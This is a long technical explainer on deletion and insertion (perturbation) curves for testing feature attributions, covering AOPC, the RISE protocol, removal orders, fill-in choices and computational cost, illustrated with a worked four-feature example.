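# Deletion and addition curves for testing feature attributions, and ways to make them cheaper

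## How removing features tests an attribution

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each feature of a machine-learning model's input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table). Each score represents how much that feature mattered to one output. For images, software usually overlays the scores on the picture as a heatmap. Dozens of methods produce such scores. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. SHAP, one of the best-known other methods, treats the features as players in a cooperative game and divides the output among them.

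Feature attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Anyone choosing a method therefore needs a way to test its scores, and deletion and addition curves are a common one. The tester removes features from the input in the order of their scores, or restores them to an empty input, and runs the model again after each change. If the scores are right, the output should fall quickly when high-scoring features are removed and slowly when low-scoring ones are.

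### Why there is no answer key

Attribution scores for a real model on real data can't be checked against the correct scores, because nobody has them. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) give the example of a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre, where the cancer centre prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images. Most of the cancer cases carry the stamp, so the model may have learned to look for it. If an attribution highlights only tissue, either the model does use the tissue or the attribution has missed the stamp. Knowing that the stamp exists doesn't settle which, since a model could rely on medical signs instead. People want attributions because, in most datasets, nobody knows which artefacts to look for.

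Researchers can build a dataset for which they know the correct attribution. Zhou and colleagues scrambled the labels of bird photographs and added an artefact that tracked the new labels, so that a model could score well only by using the artefact. This tests how an attribution method performs on altered data. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tried to generate true heatmaps from artificial images, but could do so only for very simple models, and reported that the results were a poor guide to more complex ones.

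Human judgments of an explanation cannot replace testing it on the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that looks sensible but is wrong about the model. They argue that humans cannot grade faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human annotations, such as a box around the object in a photograph, have the same problem. Covert and Lee (2022), in the lecture slides *Evaluating XAI*, add that comparing an explanation with human annotations tests the model and the explanation jointly, so a mismatch may be due to the model.

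Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and found that a third of them offered only hand-picked examples as evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can't observe the model's decision process directly and so use proxies, each with its own assumptions. Removing features is one of those proxies. It is appealing because researchers judge the attribution only by how the model responds.

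### The procedure on four features

Suppose a model outputs 1.0 for an input with four features. Features 1 to 4 contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, and removing a feature sets its contribution to zero and leaves the others unchanged. An attribution has scored the features, and the tester wants to know how good the scores are.

The tester first ranks the features by score. As Covert and Lee point out, only this ranking affects the result, so scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 do exactly as well as scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1. A good curve is therefore evidence about the order of the features, but not about whether feature 1 matters twice as much as feature 3.

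Most models need an input of fixed size, so a removed feature must be replaced with something, called the fill-in. Testers use zero, the average value, a blurred copy of the image, random noise, or values from other examples in the data. Features are easier to remove from text. *TabSHAP* (2026), for example, works on table rows written out as text, and its deletion test deletes the name and value of a column. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) write the removal step as an operator ω(x, T), which takes an input x and a set T of features to keep, and perturbs everything outside T. The four-feature example assumes a perfect fill-in. Real fill-ins are imperfect, and Covert and Lee warn that the choice can make a big difference to the result.

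Then the tester removes the features one by one in the explanation's order, without putting any back, and records the output each time. With the order 1, 2, 3, 4 the outputs are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Nauta and colleagues call this incremental deletion, and their definition also allows perturbing the features instead of deleting them. In what they call incremental addition, the tester starts with an "empty" input, all fill-in, and puts features back one by one. The recorded output is usually the probability of the class the model predicted for the full input, so the test needs no labels. Log-odds or accuracy would also work, and Covert and Lee expect the choice to matter little.

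Plotting the model's output against the number of features removed gives a perturbation curve. To compare methods, the tester reduces each curve to one number. The simplest is the average height of the points, which is 0.4 for the five points in the example. Most published measures use the area under or over the curve. The area over the perturbation curve, for instance, averages the drops from the original output. Nauta and colleagues also list the number of features that must be removed before the model changes its decision. If the decision in the example changes when the output falls below 0.5, that number is two.

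### Two orders and a random one

The order 1, 2, 3, 4 is called most relevant first (MoRF), a name from Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. The reverse order, least relevant first (LeRF), starts with the lowest score.

| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
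| Least relevant first | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Random order, on average | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the catalogue of explanation metrics maintained by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the two removal orders test different things. Removing the most relevant features first tests whether they are necessary, in which case the output should drop sharply. Removing the least relevant features first tests whether the most relevant ones are sufficient, in which case the output should stay close to its original value as long as they remain.

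When contributions simply add up, as in the four-feature example, the LeRF curve is the MoRF curve rotated by 180 degrees, so either curve can be derived from the other. When features interact, the two curves can rate the same attribution differently. Suppose a model outputs 1 if feature A or feature B is present and 0 if both are removed, while feature C has no effect. An attribution that identifies A but misses that B can replace it might rank them A, C, B. Removing the least relevant features first takes out B, then C, then A. The output stays at 1 until the last step, which is the best possible LeRF result, because A alone is sufficient. Removing the most relevant features first takes out A, then C, then B. The output again stays at 1 until the last step, but this is the worst possible MoRF result, because A was never necessary. The ranking A, B, C would have brought the output to 0 after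 two removals.

Adding features back gives no new orders to test. DFKI notes that restoring features from most to least relevant produces the same inputs as deleting them from least to most relevant, but in reverse (0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 in the example). This holds only if both use the same fill-in, and Møller and colleagues observe that in practice they typically don't.

The bottom row of the table averages the curves for all 24 possible orders of the four features. This baseline is needed because a falling curve proves very little. Every order starts at the full output and ends at the empty one, and any model gets worse as its input disappears. Across the 24 orders, each feature is equally likely to be in each position, so the average output falls by 0.25 a step. A random attribution would score this on average, and an attribution earns credit only for doing better. Nauta and colleagues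 give another reason for the comparison. Interpreting the steepness of a curve assumes that most of the importance sits in a few features. If all four features contributed 0.25, every order would produce the same curve, and a correct attribution would earn no credit.

Some attribution methods score worse than a random baseline. In 2015, Samek and colleagues found that heatmaps from gradients did worse than random removal on one of three photograph collections. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) reported average insertion scores below the random baseline for two established methods, SHAP and MAPLE. Tomsett and colleagues added a tougher baseline, an edge detector, which does not use the model but produces maps that look much like attributions.

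An attribution method that passes these tests on average may still fail on individual predictions. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) used 30 randomly chosen series to test attributions for a grocery sales forecasting model, measuring the gap between the attribution's curve and a random one. The mean gap was 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion, both statistically significant. But the standard deviations across series were 0.24 and 0.44, larger than the mean gaps, so the result supports the method across many forecasts but offers little assurance about any single one.

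### Why removal is cumulative, and what it costs

A thorough test would try every combination of present and absent features, but d features have 2^d combinations. That is 16 for the example and a number with more than 15,000 digits for the pixels of a 224 by 224 image. Nauta and colleagues give the number of combinations as the reason for removing features incrementally. Removing features one at a time in a single order tests d+1 combinations, which is five of the 16 in the example, and the ranking determines which five.

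One could instead remove each feature alone and put it back before removing the next. Nauta and colleagues call this single deletion, and it takes no more computation. But it only tests inputs with one feature missing. In the model with A and B, removing either feature alone changes nothing, so neither would appear to matter. Cumulative removal also tests the input where both are missing.

Zhou and colleagues object that cumulative removal also gets this case wrong, since whichever of the two features is removed first looks useless. The objection is fair if each drop is read as the worth of the feature just removed, but it matters less for the curve as a whole, because the MoRF curve is still lowest when A and B both come before C. However, Jacovi and Goldberg trace such tests to the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently, which they explicitly decline to endorse.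 Neural networks generally don't satisfy this assumption, although the four-feature example does by construction.

A model call is one run of the model on one input. A full curve takes d+1 calls for each input and order, one on the untouched input and one after each removal. The example needs five. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so removing them one at a time takes 50,177 calls. For a thousand such images, both orders together take about 100 million calls, and each random order adds another 50 million. A simple gradient heatmap takes one forward and one backward pass to compute, so checking it can take tens of thousands of times more computation than making it.

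Removing features in larger groups reduces the number of model runs. Dividing an image into a 14 by 14 grid and removing one block at a time takes only 197 runs, but it doesn't test the order of pixels within a block. Nauta and colleagues mention that some authors skip most of the curve and run the model only after removing the k most and the k least influential features.

### Inputs unlike the training data

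A photograph with a third of its pixels painted grey is unlike anything in an ordinary image classifier's training data. Removing features produces thousands of these out-of-distribution inputs. The output may then fall because the missing pixels mattered or because the model handles grey patches badly, and the curve doesn't distinguish the two causes. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists a line of work that tries to separate them. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested whether common fill-ins for removed pixels both remove the information and keep the image from becoming too strange. None did both. They also found that 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the image was strongly out of distribution, while 80% of the deletion score came from steps where it was not. This makes sense because insertion starts from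 an image made entirely of fill-in. Comparison with a random removal order corrects for part of the problem, since random removal also produces strange images. It can't correct for all of it, because randomly scattered pixels and a solid patch over the middle of an object are strange in different ways.

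## The area over the perturbation curve: region perturbation on photographs

Samek and colleagues introduced the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) in 2015, which made removing features a standard way to score heatmaps. AOPC is the average drop in the model's output as the most relevant parts of an image are removed, so a higher value is better.

### From flipped pixels to noisy regions

AOPC generalises a test called pixel flipping. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes a network's output back layer by layer. Each neuron receives a share in proportion to its contribution to the layer above, and the pixel scores add up, at least approximately, to the output. They tried LRP on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten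 digits. In a black-and-white image, removing a pixel can mean flipping it to the other colour.

A pixel in a colour photograph has no opposite to flip to. Samek and colleagues therefore allowed any operation g that destroys the information at a location, and let a location be a whole region instead of a pixel. The heatmap supplies a list of regions r₁, r₂, …, r_L with the highest score first, and the test follows a recursive rule:

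x(0) = x
x(k) = g(x(k−1), r_k) for k = 1, …, L

Removal is thus cumulative. The name "pixel-flipping" is still used, although pixels are no longer flipped. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) uses it for replacing features with any placeholder value, and scores explanations by the area under the curve, where smaller is better.

### The formula on four features

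With f as the model's output for the class it originally predicted, the score is

AOPC = 1/(L+1) × Σ [f(x(0)) − f(x(k))], summed over k = 0, …, L

and then averaged over all images. Since f(x(0)) is the same in every term, it can come out of the sum. For a single image, AOPC is therefore the original output minus the mean height of the curve.

The four-feature model's output starts at 1.0. Removing features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives drops of 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.60. This equals the starting output minus the mean height of the curve, 1.0 − 0.4. The reverse order scores 0.40, and random order averages 0.50.

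A perfect ranking scores only 0.60 here. No ranking of four features can reach 1.0 when the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, because the k = 0 term is always zero. The score also scales with the model's confidence. If the example's output and all four contributions were half as large, the same ranking would score 0.30. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, note that researchers have since normalised AOPC for this reason.

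AOPC depends partly on the model. Samek and colleagues computed it at successive stages of training a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and found that it rose and fell with the network's accuracy. They saw AOPC as a possible way to judge networks without labels. Because AOPC depends on the network, a higher score on one network than on another isn't evidence of a better attribution method.

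### 5,040 photographs at a time

Samek and colleagues took 5,040 photographs from each of three collections: MIT Places and SUN397, which show scenes, and ILSVRC2012, part of the ImageNet collection of labelled objects. A network trained on about 2.4 million MIT Places images classified both sets of scenes, and another trained on 1.2 million ImageNet images classified the objects.

They divided each image into non-overlapping regions of 9 by 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the image. They removed a region by replacing its pixels with random values from a uniform distribution. They removed the top 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times to average out the noise. In the 2017 journal version, *Evaluating the Visualization of What a DNN Has Learned*, they explain that the regions are roughly the size of the networks' convolution filters, the small windows through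 which the networks scan an image.

They chose uniform noise because it needs no model of what images look like and treats all regions alike. They also wanted to see how the classifier behaves on inputs unlike its training data, though later critics have treated the use of such inputs as a flaw of the test. A later review, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), instead ran pixel flipping with a simple inpainting algorithm to avoid visible artefacts.

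Each repetition takes 100 model calls, and all ten can share one call on the untouched image, so each image takes 1,001 calls and 5,040 images take about 5.05 million. Samek and colleagues report that two such configurations took roughly 36 hours on a 20-core workstation. If that includes all ten repetitions, the machine ran about 78 calls a second. They describe seven variants of the three heatmap methods. Testing all seven and a random order on all three collections would take about 121 million calls, or 18 days at that speed.

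The test runs much faster because it removes regions instead of single pixels and stops after 100 removals. A region of 81 pixels covers 0.157% of an image, so the whole image has about 51,600 pixels. Using regions cuts a full curve from 51,600 removals to about 640, and stopping at 100 reduces the number by another factor of six. Removing every pixel individually would have taken over a year for one configuration. Because it stops early, the test ignores the ranking of the remaining 84% of the image. Samek and colleagues justify stopping early by arguing that only the highly relevant regions matter when comparing heatmaps, although they also say they chose 100 steps to reduce computation.

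### Relevance propagation first, gradients last

The three methods were LRP, deconvolution and sensitivity maps. Deconvolution runs the network's signals backwards to the image and discards negative ones along the way. Sensitivity maps are gradient heatmaps.

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat the random order. The sensitivity maps came last and fell below random only on SUN397. On MIT Places, with the same classifier, they beat random at least for the first removals. Samek and colleagues suggest that SUN397 images lie outside the network's training data, where its gradients are less meaningful. That fits the results, though the two collections may differ in other ways too.

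Sensitivity maps also measure something slightly different from what AOPC tests. They show how the output would respond to a small change in a pixel, while AOPC tests how much the pixel contributes now. In the journal version's example, an empty street in a picture of a scooter gets high sensitivity because adding something motorbike-like there would raise the scooter score, but covering the street with noise wouldn't necessarily lower it.

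All five researchers also co-wrote the LRP paper, so LRP's win deserves some caution. They argue that the test doesn't favour their method, since removing regions doesn't use the rule that LRP scores add up to the output. They also left both classifiers unmodified and used LRP settings from the earlier paper without tuning them.

The methods beat random ordering by much more on ILSVRC2012 than on the scene collections. Samek and colleagues attribute this to clutter in the scenes, where evidence for the class is almost everywhere and a random region often contains some. A small lead over random ordering can therefore be due to the images rather than the methods.

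### Where the curve stops

Samek and colleagues plotted AOPC against the number of steps L instead of reporting only its value at L = 100. The four-feature example shows why this is useful.

| Removal order | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 2, 3, 1, 4 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Random, on average | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
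| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The order 1, 4, 3, 2 scores higher than 2, 3, 1, 4 if the tester stops after one or two removals, but lower if the tester continues, because it places the most important feature first and the second most important last. Both results are correct, but a paper that reports AOPC at a single L shows only one of them. The best order's lead over random also shrinks, from 60% at L = 1 to 20% at L = 4.

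Something similar happens with real networks. In the 2020 review, integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, produced by far the steepest initial fall, but its curve then flattened out. The review connects this to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a network to make mistakes, and reports that LRP and occlusion (scoring a patch by covering it) did not have this problem. A steep early fall may therefore mean that the attribution found pixels that easily disrupt the network when changed, which is not quite what the test is meant to measure.

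### The area between two curves

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, address this concern, which they credit to Ancona and colleagues. They therefore also removed the least relevant tiles first (LeRF), which tests sufficiency, and measured the area between the two curves.

In the four-feature example, the least relevant first (LeRF) curve has a mean height of 0.6 and the most relevant first (MoRF) curve has a mean height of 0.4, so the area between them is 0.20. A random ranking scores zero on average, because reversing a random order gives another random order. To compare networks with different levels of confidence, Schulz and colleagues first rescaled each output probability p to (p − b)/(t − b), where t is the network's average top probability on intact images and b is its average output on fully degraded ones.

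They ran the test on the full ImageNet validation set with two networks, replacing tiles of 8 by 8 or 14 by 14 pixels with a constant value. On ResNet-50 with the smaller tiles, plain gradients scored 0.002, saliency maps 0.287, integrated gradients 0.401 and guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, 0.491. Their own method, which adds noise inside the network to measure how much information each area provides, scored 0.573. But they had tuned its settings on this measure, while the competing methods used their inventors' recommended settings.

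Schulz and colleagues also replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. Guided backpropagation's heatmaps stayed similar even after they had randomised much of the network, so they concluded that the method does not explain predictions faithfully. Yet it beat integrated gradients on the area between the curves, so a high score there can't be enough to establish faithfulness.

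In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) arrived at the same area, without the rescaling, while working on a different problem. They compared three attribution methods under each combination of two fill-ins and both removal orders. Integrated gradients came first in two of these four tests and last in the other two.

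Their explanation starts from B, the mean height of the random curve. If MoRF and LeRF stand for the mean heights of a ranking's two curves, its gain over random is B − MoRF in the MoRF test and LeRF − B in the LeRF test. With outputs between 0 and 1, the first gain can't exceed B and the second can't exceed 1 − B. If a crude fill-in ruins the prediction almost immediately, B might be, say, 0.1. Even a perfect ranking can then beat random by at most 0.1 in the MoRF test, but by up to 0.9 in the LeRF test. A fill-in that has little effect on the prediction makes B high, which leaves more room in the MoRF test and less in the LeRF test.

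Adding the gains makes B cancel:

(B − MoRF) + (LeRF − B) = LeRF − MoRF

Blücher and colleagues call this sum the symmetric relevance gain. Its upper limit is 1 regardless of the fill-in. In the four-feature example, B is 0.5, each gain is 0.1, and the sum is again 0.20.

They tested the symmetric gain on 100 ImageNet images with 40 removal set-ups, which combined five fill-ins, four region sizes and two versions of a network. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings of the attribution methods with MoRF, 23 with LeRF and 7 with the symmetric gain. Those 7 rankings differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. LRP's score also varied much less across the set-ups, with a variance of 0.0005 for the symmetric gain, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the one-sided gains.

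This is good evidence that the symmetric gain makes benchmarks easier to reproduce, but weaker evidence that the rankings are correct, since 40 set-ups can agree and still share a bias. In Blücher and colleagues' final comparison, Shapley values, which score a feature by its average effect when added to many combinations of the others, came first with 0.47, against 0.35 for LRP. Shapley values are computed by removing features, so they have an advantage in a test that also removes features, particularly if both use the same fill-in. Blücher and colleagues found that Shapley values still won with a mismatched fill-in, at 0.40. LRP takes far less compute because it needs only one backward pass.

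Combining the two orders can also hide how well a ranking does on each. In the earlier example with the interchangeable features A and B, the ranking A, C, B had the best possible LeRF curve and the worst possible MoRF curve. Both have a mean height of 0.75, so the area between them is zero, the same as for a random ranking. Running both orders on the four-feature example takes eight model calls instead of five, since they share the full and the empty input. It seems wasteful to compute both curves and report only the difference.

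### When the output is negative

AOPC assumes that removing evidence lowers the output. This holds for the probability of a predicted class, but some two-class models output a single number whose sign gives the decision. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to predict from an EEG, a recording of brain activity, which fist, left or right, a person is moving or imagining moving. When the output is negative, removing evidence for the decision raises the output towards zero.

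Suppose the four features contribute −0.4, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, for an output of −1.0. This is the correct order to remove them in, but the standard formula gives −0.60, so a perfect attribution would average zero across this example and the original one. To correct this, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues multiply each recording's sum by the sign of its original output, which turns −0.60 into 0.60.

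The removal order has to change too. Sorting the scores from highest to lowest would now start with −0.1, the weakest evidence. If some features supported the other class, this order would remove them first and make the model more confident in its decision. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues sort by the score multiplied by the sign of the output, so they always remove the strongest support for the model's decision first.

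They removed ten EEG channels, one at a time, from each of 596 recordings, which takes 6,556 model calls per ranking method. LRP scored 0.804, gradients multiplied by the input 0.340 and random order 0.052. A single order for all recordings, based on the absolute values of the averaged LRP scores, scored only 0.393, so the individual heatmaps contain information that the average loses. These scores can't be compared with the AOPC values for photographs, because the model's output is not a probability and has no upper limit. LRP's standard deviation across recordings was 0.860, larger than its mean, and the test covered only the best of five training runs.

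## Deletion and insertion scores: the RISE protocol

AOPC, as Samek and colleagues first used it, only tracks the model's output as the most relevant parts of an image are removed. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) added a curve that starts from a blurred image and tracks the output as the most relevant pixels are restored. They called the areas under the two curves the deletion score and the insertion score. Many later papers on image attribution report both.

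### Two areas and a step size

RISE is also the name of the attribution method that Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to test. It doesn't need access to the model's internals. It darkens parts of the image with thousands of random masks, each a 7 by 7 pattern stretched smoothly over the image, and records the probability of the predicted class for each masked image. A pixel scores highly if the probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

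To compute the deletion score, the tester sets the N highest-scoring pixels to zero, runs the model, sets the next N to zero, and continues until the image is black. The score is the area under the curve of the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and lower is better. For the insertion score, the tester starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels N at a time, from the highest-scoring down, and a larger area is better. Both areas lie between 0 and 1.

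With the correct ranking, the deletion and insertion curves in the four-feature example have mean heights of 0.4 and 0.6. If the points are joined with straight lines, the areas under the curves are 0.375 and 0.625. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, point out that the choice of measure can't change which of two rankings scores better, because the difference comes from the end points, which all rankings share.

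They read their deletion score of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross as meaning, roughly, that 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier stops recognizing the bird. This reading is exact only if the probability stays at 1 and then drops suddenly to 0. A probability that falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the first 54% of the pixels gives the same score.

Petsiuk and colleagues do not specify N, the number of pixels changed at each step, in their published algorithm. According to *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023), their code sets N to the side length of a square image, so each curve takes N steps. A 224 by 224 image therefore needs 225 model calls per curve, or 449 for both, since they share the intact image. RISE itself needs 4,000 or 8,000 calls to make a heatmap, so in this case testing the heatmap takes far fewer calls than producing it.

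Step sizes vary in later work. *Poly-CAM* (2022) keeps the 224 steps, while *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) changes 1,792 pixels at a time, which gives 28 steps. Xplique, a software library from the research project DEEL, uses ten steps by default, and according to its documentation, the number of steps can change the score drastically.

### The scores on ImageNet

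Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with three other methods on the ImageNet validation set, using the classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16. Grad-CAM builds a coarse heatmap from a network's feature maps and their gradients. The sliding-window method covers one 64 by 64 pixel square at a time and measures the effect on the classifier's output. LIME hides random patches of the image and fits a simple linear model to the outputs.

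| Test | RISE | LIME | Grad-CAM | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, ResNet50 | 0.1076 | 0.1217 | 0.1232 | 0.1421 |
| Deletion, VGG16 | 0.0980 | 0.1014 | 0.1087 | 0.1158 |
| Insertion, ResNet50 | 0.7267 | 0.6940 | 0.6766 | 0.6618 |
| Insertion, VGG16 | 0.6663 | 0.6167 | 0.6149 | 0.5917 |

RISE has the best score in every row, but its lead over LIME on VGG16 deletion is only 0.0034, and RISE's score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 across three runs. RISE may also have an advantage in the deletion test, because its masks darken pixels towards zero and the test sets pixels to zero. This probably doesn't explain all of its lead, since RISE leads by more on insertion, which uses blur. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking, so it doesn't show how close one would come to an insertion score of 0.7267.

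### Why deletion uses black and insertion uses blur

Petsiuk and colleagues worried that the fill-in could create false evidence. If the first pixels inserted onto a plain grey canvas happen to form an oval, the classifier may label the image a balloon. This happens less with a blurred canvas because there are no sharp edges around the inserted region. They add that blur gave every method a higher insertion score. This is a weaker reason to use blur, because a blurred photograph may already be partly recognisable before the tester inserts anything.

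For deletion, RISE sets pixels to a constant value so that the classifier fails as quickly as possible. Blurring a small region doesn't do this well, because a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings and from what remains in the blur.

Both arguments seem reasonable, but the concern about false evidence applies to deletion too, since a black patch also has a shape and sharp edges. Black also leaves pixels that are already black unchanged. *Poly-CAM* uses blur for both tests. Møller and colleagues tried noise, zero and blur when scoring three attribution methods on one network. RISE's combined score ranged from 0.198 to 0.267 across these fill-ins, but the three methods stayed in the same order. Blücher and colleagues found that the fill-in can change the order too.

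### Insertion is deletion read backwards

Comparing the inputs step by step shows why insertion and deletion with a single fill-in are equivalent, as DFKI notes. Let T(k) be the k highest-scoring of d features. After k insertions, the features in T(k) have their original values and all others are fill-in. Now suppose the tester deletes the least relevant features first (LeRF) and stops after d − k removals. The d − k lowest-scoring features are fill-in, which again leaves exactly T(k). The model receives the same input both times, so

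insertion(k) = LeRF deletion(d − k), for k = 0, …, d.

The areas under the two curves are therefore equal. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, note that this equality requires the full curves. They stop their deletion curves after at most 15% of the pixels. Deleting the lowest-ranked 15% gives nearly intact images, while inserting the top-ranked 15% gives nearly empty ones, so the two partial curves share no inputs.

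RISE's deletion and insertion scores still differ for two reasons. The deletion test deletes the most relevant features first (MoRF), whereas the insertion curve corresponds to deleting the least relevant first. The two tests also use different fill-ins. Using black for both would remove only the second difference.

Møller and colleagues state that the two areas sum to one if the fill-in is the same. This is true of their deletion curve, which removes the least relevant features first and plots one minus the output, but it isn't generally true of RISE's scores. In the four-feature example, their deletion curve has heights of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0. Its mean is 0.4, and the insertion mean is 0.6. (Their formula leaves out the starting point, which adds an error that is negligible for images.) RISE's scores also sum to one in this example, but only because the features' contributions are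 additive. On ResNet50, RISE's reported scores sum to 0.83.

The identity also explains a common combined score, the insertion score minus the deletion score, which both *Poly-CAM* and Møller and colleagues use. When both scores use the same fill-in, this difference is Blücher and colleagues' symmetric relevance gain, and the random baselines cancel. They don't cancel with RISE's two fill-ins. If random orders average 0.5 with blur and 0.3 with black, a random ranking scores 0.2 on average instead of zero.

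### Either feature suffices, or both are needed

Two variants of the four-feature model show why it is useful to have both scores. In the first, the output is 1 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present, and 0 otherwise. In the second, the output is 1 only if both are present. Features 3 and 4 affect neither model, and both tests use the same fill-in. The table gives the mean heights of the curves.

| Model | Order | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
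|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Either suffices | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Either suffices | Random, on average | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both needed | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Both needed | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both needed | Random, on average | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The order 1, 3, 4, 2 puts an important feature last. When either feature 1 or feature 2 is enough, as with the interchangeable features A and B earlier, insertion can't detect this mistake because feature 1 alone brings the output to 1. The mistake does show up in the deletion score, which is worse than random.

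When both features are needed, removing feature 1 immediately brings the output to 0, so deletion gives both orders the same score. During insertion, the output stays at 0 until feature 2 is added last, so this time the insertion score is worse than random.

Hama and colleagues have a formula that covers both cases. They split the output into effects Δ(u), one for each group u of features, where Δ(u) is the part that appears only when the whole group has changed. If p(u) is the position of the group's last member in the order, the heights of the curve sum to

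Σ (n − p(u) + 1) × Δ(u), over all groups u of the n features.

When either feature suffices, features 1 and 2 each have an effect of +1, and the pair has an effect of −1 because the second feature adds nothing once the first is present. If feature 2 comes after feature 1, its +1 and the pair's −1 start at the same step and cancel, so the position of feature 2 does not affect the insertion score. When both features are needed, the only effect is +1 for the pair, and it starts when the second feature is inserted.

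Real attribution methods can also do better on one score at the expense of the other. *Path Choice Matters* computes attributions by following a path between a photograph and an empty image. On ImageNet, a path from the photograph to the empty image gave a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.659. The opposite path gave a worse deletion score, 0.199, but a much better insertion score, 1.330. Adding the two attributions gave scores in between.

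Such conflicts are not always measurement error. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argue that explanations leave some details unspecified, which the criteria fill in differently. Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. If either a low income or a short credit history is enough for a refusal, an applicant with both who is told only about income could raise it and be refused again. Deletion is the better test here because it penalises an explanation that leaves out the second reason.

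### Probability or raw score

Petsiuk and colleagues plot the probability of the predicted class. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. Some testers, including Gevaert and colleagues, plot the logit instead.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) argues for measuring probabilities rather than logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a logit can fall without any change in the model's behaviour. For example, if two classes have logits of 4 and 0, the first has a probability of 98%. If removing a feature lowers both logits by 2, the first class's logit halves but its probability is still 98%. If the removal instead raises the second class's logit to 4, the first class's probability drops to 50%, even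 though its own logit hasn't changed.

Probabilities have their own problem, since they barely change when the model is very confident. With two classes, a lead of 8 in the logits gives a probability of 99.97% and a lead of 4 still gives 98.2%, so halving the lead would hardly change the probability. Plotting the lead itself avoids both problems, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* uses logit differences, or logits with the average subtracted, elsewhere in its experiments. But these scores have no fixed range. *Path Choice Matters* reports areas from −0.90 to 1.51 on CIFAR-10. These can't be areas under a probability curve, so they aren't comparable with RISE's.

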